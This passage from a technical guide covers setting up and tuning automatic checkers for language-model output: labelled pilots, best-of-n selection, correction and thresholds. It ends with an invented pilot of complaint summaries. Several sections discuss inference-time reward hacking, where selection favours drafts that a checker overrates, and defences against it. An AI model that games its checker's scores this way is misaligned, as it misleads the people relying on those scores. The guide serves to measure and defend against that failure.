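In translation, a second pass can help even without a checker's comments. When the model translates two sentences together, it writes the first before it has translated the second. The researchers found that the model translated the same sentence worse when it came first than when it came second, and that a second pass almost eliminated the difference. An earlier draft gives the model useful context for translation, whereas Verma's small models mainly copied the failed programs they were given.

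Shortening the prompt may reduce the loss of accuracy. When the prompt included only the first and latest translations, the sequence scored better than independent drafts on both COMET (83.7 compared with 83.5) and MetricX-24 (2.56 compared with 3.01, where lower is better). With all the earlier translations in the prompt, it scored 83.3 on COMET, slightly worse than independent drafts. The annotators did not rate the version with the shorter prompt, so it is unclear whether that version keeps the gain in fluency.

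## How to set up and tune a checked system

No single method works best in every case, so the choice should be based on measurements of the system's own output. The steps below are in a fixed order because later steps use numbers from earlier ones.

### Step 1: Label a pilot

The first step is to run the checker on a random sample of real outputs and have people mark the errors without seeing its verdicts, which might sway them. The sample must include outputs that the checker passed, because misses appear only there. It should also include several drafts for each prompt, which step 2 needs.

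When errors are rare, labelling a larger share of the flagged outputs than of the passed ones saves work but leaves the miss rate uncertain. Suppose the checker flags 500 of 10,000 outputs, and people label 200 flagged and 200 passed ones. That gives a good estimate of flag precision. But each labelled output that passed represents 47.5 passed outputs, so finding one more error in that sample adds 47.5 to the estimated number of misses.

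Only correct outputs count toward the false-alarm rate, and comparing the rate between groups takes many of them. Reliably distinguishing a 10% rate from a 20% rate takes about 200 correct outputs in each group. If the checker flags none of 100 correct outputs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. Few pilots can cover every combination of length, topic and dialect. It makes sense to start with length, since long texts give a checker more chances to raise a false alarm, and then add samples from the topics and dialects where a false alarm would do the most harm.

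*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a stronger but more expensive automatic judge could supply the labels for a one-time calibration. This is cheaper than human labelling, but it misses any mistakes that the judge and the checker share, so people should still label part of the pilot.

Finally, half of the prompts should be set aside for testing the chosen settings. All drafts of a prompt should go in the same half, because they share its difficulty.

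### Step 2: Test whether the checker ranks drafts of the same prompt

A checker can look accurate just because it recognises easy prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Across all answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. The correlation fell to 0.27 when each prompt's average was subtracted from both sets of scores.

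Landesberg measured the practical value of the scores by how much of the possible gain they recover:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best choice − quality of a random choice)

GPT-5 recovered 21% of the possible gain. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The pilot should use drafts from the real generator, because obviously bad answers make the test too easy. Adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, though the judge was no better at telling the good answers apart. In a trial closer to real use, with several answers from one model, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was 2.2%. That trial had only 24 prompts, so the recovery figure is very uncertain.

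For best-of-4, Landesberg roughly estimates that recovering a quarter of the possible gain takes a within-prompt correlation of 0.17, recovering half takes about 0.42, and recovering three quarters takes 0.76. The first estimate is too optimistic for GPT-5, which recovered only 21% of the gain with a correlation of 0.27.

Ignoring differences between prompts can also lead to a bad threshold. Iyengar's SPLIT method uses a labelled pilot to divide a compute budget between drafts and checks. When SPLIT used one average error rate for the checker across all software bugs, it chose too strict a threshold for 16 drafts. Across all numbers of drafts, its choices were 2.36 percentage points below the best possible, compared with 0.33 when it let the error rates vary by bug.

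### Improving a weak ranking

Rescaling the scores doesn't help because it leaves the order of the drafts unchanged. In Landesberg's tests, rescaling improved the overall correlation by about 23% but had almost no effect on recovery.

Comparing drafts directly can help when many of them have tied scores. GPT-5 gave only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs were ties. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking which answer was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. However, some of those pairs were easy. When Landesberg accounted for token use, comparing every pair among four answers also did worse than scoring each answer separately. Direct comparison is therefore most promising for a final choice between two drafts.

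Asking more judges can help or hurt. Let t₁ and f₁ be the shares of correct and wrong drafts that one call passes, and tₖ and fₖ the shares that a majority of k calls passes. Iyengar proves that the vote lowers the precision of passing drafts exactly when

fₖ / f₁ > tₖ / t₁

Suppose 40% of drafts are correct. Of the wrong drafts, 60% each pass 75% of detector calls, and the rest each pass 5%. A single call then accepts 47% of wrong drafts, while a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60%. If every call accepts the same 90% of correct drafts, voting lowers precision from 56% to 50%. But if each correct draft instead passes 60% of calls, the vote accepts all correct drafts and raises precision from 46% to 53%.

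With real judges, nine calls lowered this precision on 61% of MATH-500 tasks and raised it on 86% of GPQA tasks. Before adding calls, it helps to check whether most of the judges or only a few accept the wrong drafts in the pilot.

Different checkers are more useful together if they make different mistakes. In a simplified model with equally accurate checkers, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, derive a formula that amounts to

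equivalent number of independent checkers = m / (1 + η(m − 1))

where m is the number of checkers and η is the correlation between their scores. With a correlation of 0.5, nine checkers are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of checkers is worth more than two.

Better checkers should count for more, but estimating their weights takes many labels, so a plain average is safer when only a handful are available. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 checkers whose success rates differed by up to 37.5 points. Weights estimated from a full set of labels gave up to 11.2 points more accuracy than a plain average. With only 1% of the labels, the weighted accuracy fell by 20.1% on average.

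Weaver estimates each checker's weight mainly from how often the checkers agree. Suppose half of all drafts are correct, and two checkers each pass 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, both pass a draft 42.5% of the time. If each passed 55% of drafts at random, both would pass a draft only about 30% of the time. The extra agreement shows that the checkers respond to quality, but shared mistakes also create agreement and can make bad checkers look accurate. Weaver still beat plain averaging by 17.1% on reasoning and mathematics tasks. A small model trained to imitate the combined score kept 98.7% of the accuracy and cut the checking compute by 99.97%.

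### Step 3: Estimate repair success and the break rate

You can measure the repair success and the break rate by running the corrector on every flagged output in the pilot and having people label the results. These two numbers determine the break-even precision.

The break rate is usually harder to estimate, because a pilot contains few outputs that are correct but flagged. If the corrector breaks none of 20 such outputs, the true rate could still be nearly 14%. More cases can be collected by telling the corrector that some passed outputs are wrong. However, outputs that trigger false alarms may also be easier to break, so this test could underestimate the rate.

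Readers should also compare the fluency of the whole text before and after each edit. A comparison with Verma's placebo prompt shows whether the checker's comments add anything.

### Step 4: Choose an action

| What the pilot shows | Choice |
|---|---|
| Most failed prompts have a correct draft among several, and the checker ranks it highly | Resampling |
| Correct drafts are rare, but the checker locates errors or supplies the right value, and flag precision is well above break-even | Correction |
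| Resampling removes some errors, while others are local and easy to repair | Select a draft, then correct only the second kind |
| The checker hardly ranks drafts, and flag precision is near or below break-even | No automatic change |

A system that combines resampling with correction needs a second measurement of flag precision, taken on the drafts that resampling selects. These drafts contain fewer errors, so correction that improves ordinary drafts may make these worse.

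Adding a second generator often helps less than expected because models tend to fail on the same tasks. On the MATH problems, combining Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B would have raised success by 5 points if their failures had been independent. According to Iyengar, the actual gain was 1.6 points.

Adaptive retrying draws more answers only when the checker rejects the early ones. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B as a checker that reads two answers together, explains their faults and rates each from 0 to 10. The system draws more only if the checker judges both to be wrong. On competition mathematics, it was more accurate than a majority vote when the limit on the number of answers was low and about equal when the limit was high, and it usually used fewer tokens. With answers from Qwen3-32B, it scored 77% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest,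 using three quarters of the tokens that voting used.

The training discouraged confident mistakes. The reward for a rating v is ln(0.1 + 0.08v) if the answer is correct and ln(0.9 − 0.08v) if it is wrong. Rating a wrong answer 10 gives a reward of −2.30, while rating it 5 gives −0.69. If the checker estimates that an answer is 80% likely to be right, a rating of 8.75 maximizes its expected reward. Before training, the model gave nearly everything a high rating, which would have prevented most retries.

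The researchers also used the checker's explanations to guide a new answer. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 65% to 71% when GPT-OSS-20B wrote the new answer, but by only one point when Qwen3-8B did. AIME has 30 questions a year, so even the larger gain is about two questions.

### Step 5: Set the threshold and the number of drafts

You can choose settings by simulating each combination on the pilot and picking the best one that fits the budget. SPLIT's pilot typically had 8 to 64 drafts per task, with correctness labels and checker verdicts. The planner estimated how difficulty and checker errors varied between tasks, then picked the combination with the highest predicted success. Iyengar calibrated the planner on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half.

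The table shows regret, the number of percentage points by which a choice fell short of the best choice in hindsight.

| Decision | SPLIT | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Models and drafts for MATH, simulated checker | 0.54 | Strongest model: 12.35; equal mix: 16.73 |
| Models and drafts for programming contests, real tests | 0.62 | Strongest model: 0.94; equal mix: 2.33 |
| Judge calls for MATH-500 | 0.06 | One call: 0.10; nine calls: 1.69 |
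| Judge calls for GPQA | 0.02 | One call: 2.58; nine calls: 3.84 |
| Threshold for software bugs | 0.33 | Threshold of 0.5: 2.62; no checker: 3.58 |

Each fixed rule did badly in at least one case. On MATH, for example, using only the strongest model failed at small budgets because a single draft used too much of the budget. On the programming contests, SPLIT's advantage over the strongest model could be due to chance. SPLIT has several versions, and the table shows one well suited to each decision. For software bugs, the version that picks its own model of the checker had a regret of 0.56.

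SPLIT can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because it only has to rank the options. On MATH, its largest forecasting error averaged 11.1 points. But the pilot must represent current use. When Iyengar calibrated on a few old software agents, every forecasting method badly underestimated the newer ones.

The best threshold depends on how many drafts the system can draw. For software bugs, SPLIT used no checker with one draft, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. With more drafts, rejecting a correct one matters less and accepting a wrong one matters more. On the same tasks, returning the highest-scoring draft beat every fixed threshold with two or more drafts, so the pilot should test both methods.

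Best-of-n also needs an upper limit on n. Khalaf and colleagues convert each checker score to its percentile u among the generator's drafts. If q(u) is the average true quality of drafts at that percentile, then

expected quality of best-of-n = ∫₀¹ q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

HedgeTune finds the number of drafts, n, at which expected quality stops rising. Suppose a draft's quality is q(u) = u − u⁵⁰, where u is the percentile of its score, written as a fraction. Quality then rises with the score up to about the 92nd percentile and falls sharply after that. Expected quality is 0.48 with one draft and peaks at 0.75 with seven. It falls back to 0.48 with 50 drafts and to 0.32 with 100.

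Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve can change direction only once, but this requires an extra condition, such as true quality rising and falling at most once as the score increases. Suppose the only correct drafts are those scoring between the 50th and 90th percentiles and those scoring in the top 0.1%. The success rate then rises from 40% with one draft to 61% with three, falls to 10% with 100, and rises again to nearly 100% with 10,000.

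A pilot can support a large n only if it has enough labelled drafts near the top of the score range. The winner of best-of-100 comes from the top 1% of scores 63% of the time, and a pilot with 200 drafts has only two in that range.

### Safeguards against overrated drafts and needless edits

A small n is the simplest safeguard. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal when success means beating another draft in a pairwise comparison. It also proposes choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction of drafts, with a guarantee that doesn't weaken as the number of drafts grows. In the example above, choosing from the top seventh of a very large number of drafts gives a quality of 0.79, slightly better than best-of-7, but takes far more compute.

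Soft best-of-n also chooses partly at random. It picks each draft with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so λ = 0 ignores the checker and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. A suitable λ kept quality at its peak when best-of-n over-optimised the checker's score. The best λ was zero when the checker was always misleading. A larger reward model supplied the "true" quality scores, so the test doesn't show what human readers would prefer.

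The system can also penalise drafts that are unlike the generator's usual output, where the checker has had less chance to learn. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the checker's internal features on typical drafts. A large prediction error marks a draft as unusual, and the system subtracts a multiple of that error from the draft's score. They drew up to 512 drafts per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each table cell shows the highest accuracy at any number of drafts, followed by the accuracy at 512.

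| Test | Checker alone | Checker and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On the two harder tests, the system did better without the checker's score. Some of the gain may come from answer format. In one example, the checker ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, while the penalised score ranked it 996th, probably because the answer did not end in the required format. In ordinary prose, the same penalty could remove correct text in an uncommon dialect or style, so the penalty needs its own test on the groups from step 1.

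The generator's probabilities can serve a similar purpose. Wang and colleagues add each draft's log-probability to the checkers' scores and set all the weights using a small set of labelled prompts. A weight can be negative if a checker tends to score wrong drafts higher than correct ones. A simpler version is a likelihood floor, which discards drafts with an unusually low average log-probability per token. The average is better than the total, which would penalise long drafts. Neither measure guarantees fluency, so people should read some of the drafts the floor removes.

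For correction, a good default is to keep the original unless the edit is clearly better. If the two are equally good and the checker's scores contain independent random errors, the edit gets the better score half the time. If those errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, requiring the edit to beat the original's score by 2.3σ lowers the chance of a needless change to 5%. The margin doesn't protect against a consistent bias, such as one toward shorter text, so an independent checker or a person should make the comparison where possible.

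### Step 6: Decide what happens when nothing passes

The system can return its best draft, give no answer or ask a person. Let c be the chance that the best rejected draft is correct, and h the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. Returning the draft is better than giving no answer if

c > h / (1 + h)

If the two matter equally, the draft needs more than a 50% chance of being right. The pilot should measure c on prompts where every draft failed, because these prompts are harder than average.

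If the checker flags the same statement in every draft, a person should find out whether the generator keeps making the same mistake or the checker keeps raising the same false alarm.

### Step 7: Judge the result with people and other instruments

Readers should compare the system's output with what it would have returned had there been no checker, without knowing which is which. They should judge accuracy and fluency separately, and see outputs the checker passed as well as those it flagged. If there is no real difference, chance alone could move the preference in 200 comparisons about 7 percentage points either way from 50%.

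Automatic measures can cover more text, but they should work differently from the checker and should not be used to select outputs. Tracking length, the share of clean texts that get edited, unanswered prompts and total compute also helps. Leaving a small random share of outputs unchecked keeps the comparison between checked and unchecked outputs current. The pilot needs to be repeated when the generator changes.

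| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Checker scores rise but human ratings don't | Selection finds drafts that the checker overrates | Read the top-scoring drafts and lower n |
| Outputs get shorter | The checker prefers short texts, or correction deletes too much | Measure false alarms by length and look at deletions |
| The system often edits clean texts | Many small checks on each text, or errors rarer than in the pilot | Check the whole text first and recalculate flag precision |
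| Retries never trigger | The checker passes nearly everything, or can't read the output | Test it on known errors in the same format |
| Every draft fails on certain topics | The checker repeats a false alarm, or the generator repeats an error | Have a person label these drafts |
| Many drafts tie for the top score | The scoring scale is too coarse | Try direct comparisons |

### An invented pilot of 200 outputs

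The numbers in this example are invented. A company wants to check summaries of customer complaints. It draws two summaries for each of 100 complaints, and people label all 200. They find 160 correct and 40 wrong. All intervals below are 95% intervals. Those for single rates are slightly too narrow because they treat the summaries as independent.

The checker flags 34 of the wrong summaries and 16 of the correct ones. Its recall is therefore 85% (71–93%), its false-alarm rate is 10% (6–16%) and its flag precision is 68%. It flags 3 of 80 short correct summaries but 13 of 80 long ones, a difference of 12.5 percentage points (3–22), so the length bias is probably real. It flags 3 of 10 correct summaries in a regional dialect, but the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 60%, so the company needs more labeled summaries in that dialect.

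The checker ranks the correct summary above the wrong one in 90% of all pairs of one correct and one wrong summary, including pairs from different complaints. But only 24 complaints have one correct and one wrong summary, and on these it ranks the correct one higher 19 times, or 79% (60–91%).

The company runs its corrector on the 50 flagged summaries. It fixes 16 of the 34 wrong ones and breaks 4 of the 16 correct ones. At those rates, correction breaks even at a detector precision of about 35%, well below the measured 68%, although the true break rate could be anywhere from 10% to 49%.

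| Method | Correct | Change from one draft | Average drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 80% | – | 1 |
| Best of two | 87% | +7 points (2–12) | 2 |
| Second draft only if the first has a flag | 86.5% | +6.5 points (2–11) | 1.25 |
| Correction | 86% | +6 points (2–10) | 1, plus 0.25 rewrites |

The pilot is too small to show which method is most accurate, so the company considers fluency and cost. Readers find 14 of the corrected summaries less fluent than the originals and 3 of them more fluent. They see no such difference between first and second drafts. The company therefore draws a second draft only when the checker flags the first, and keeps whichever scores better.

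For 11 complaints, the checker flags both drafts, and in 9 of these cases the better-scoring draft is wrong. The company sends such cases to a person. About 5% of the remaining summaries are wrong, but with so few errors the true rate could be from 2% to 12%. Before launch, the company tests the same settings on new complaints, with more long summaries and more in the regional dialect.
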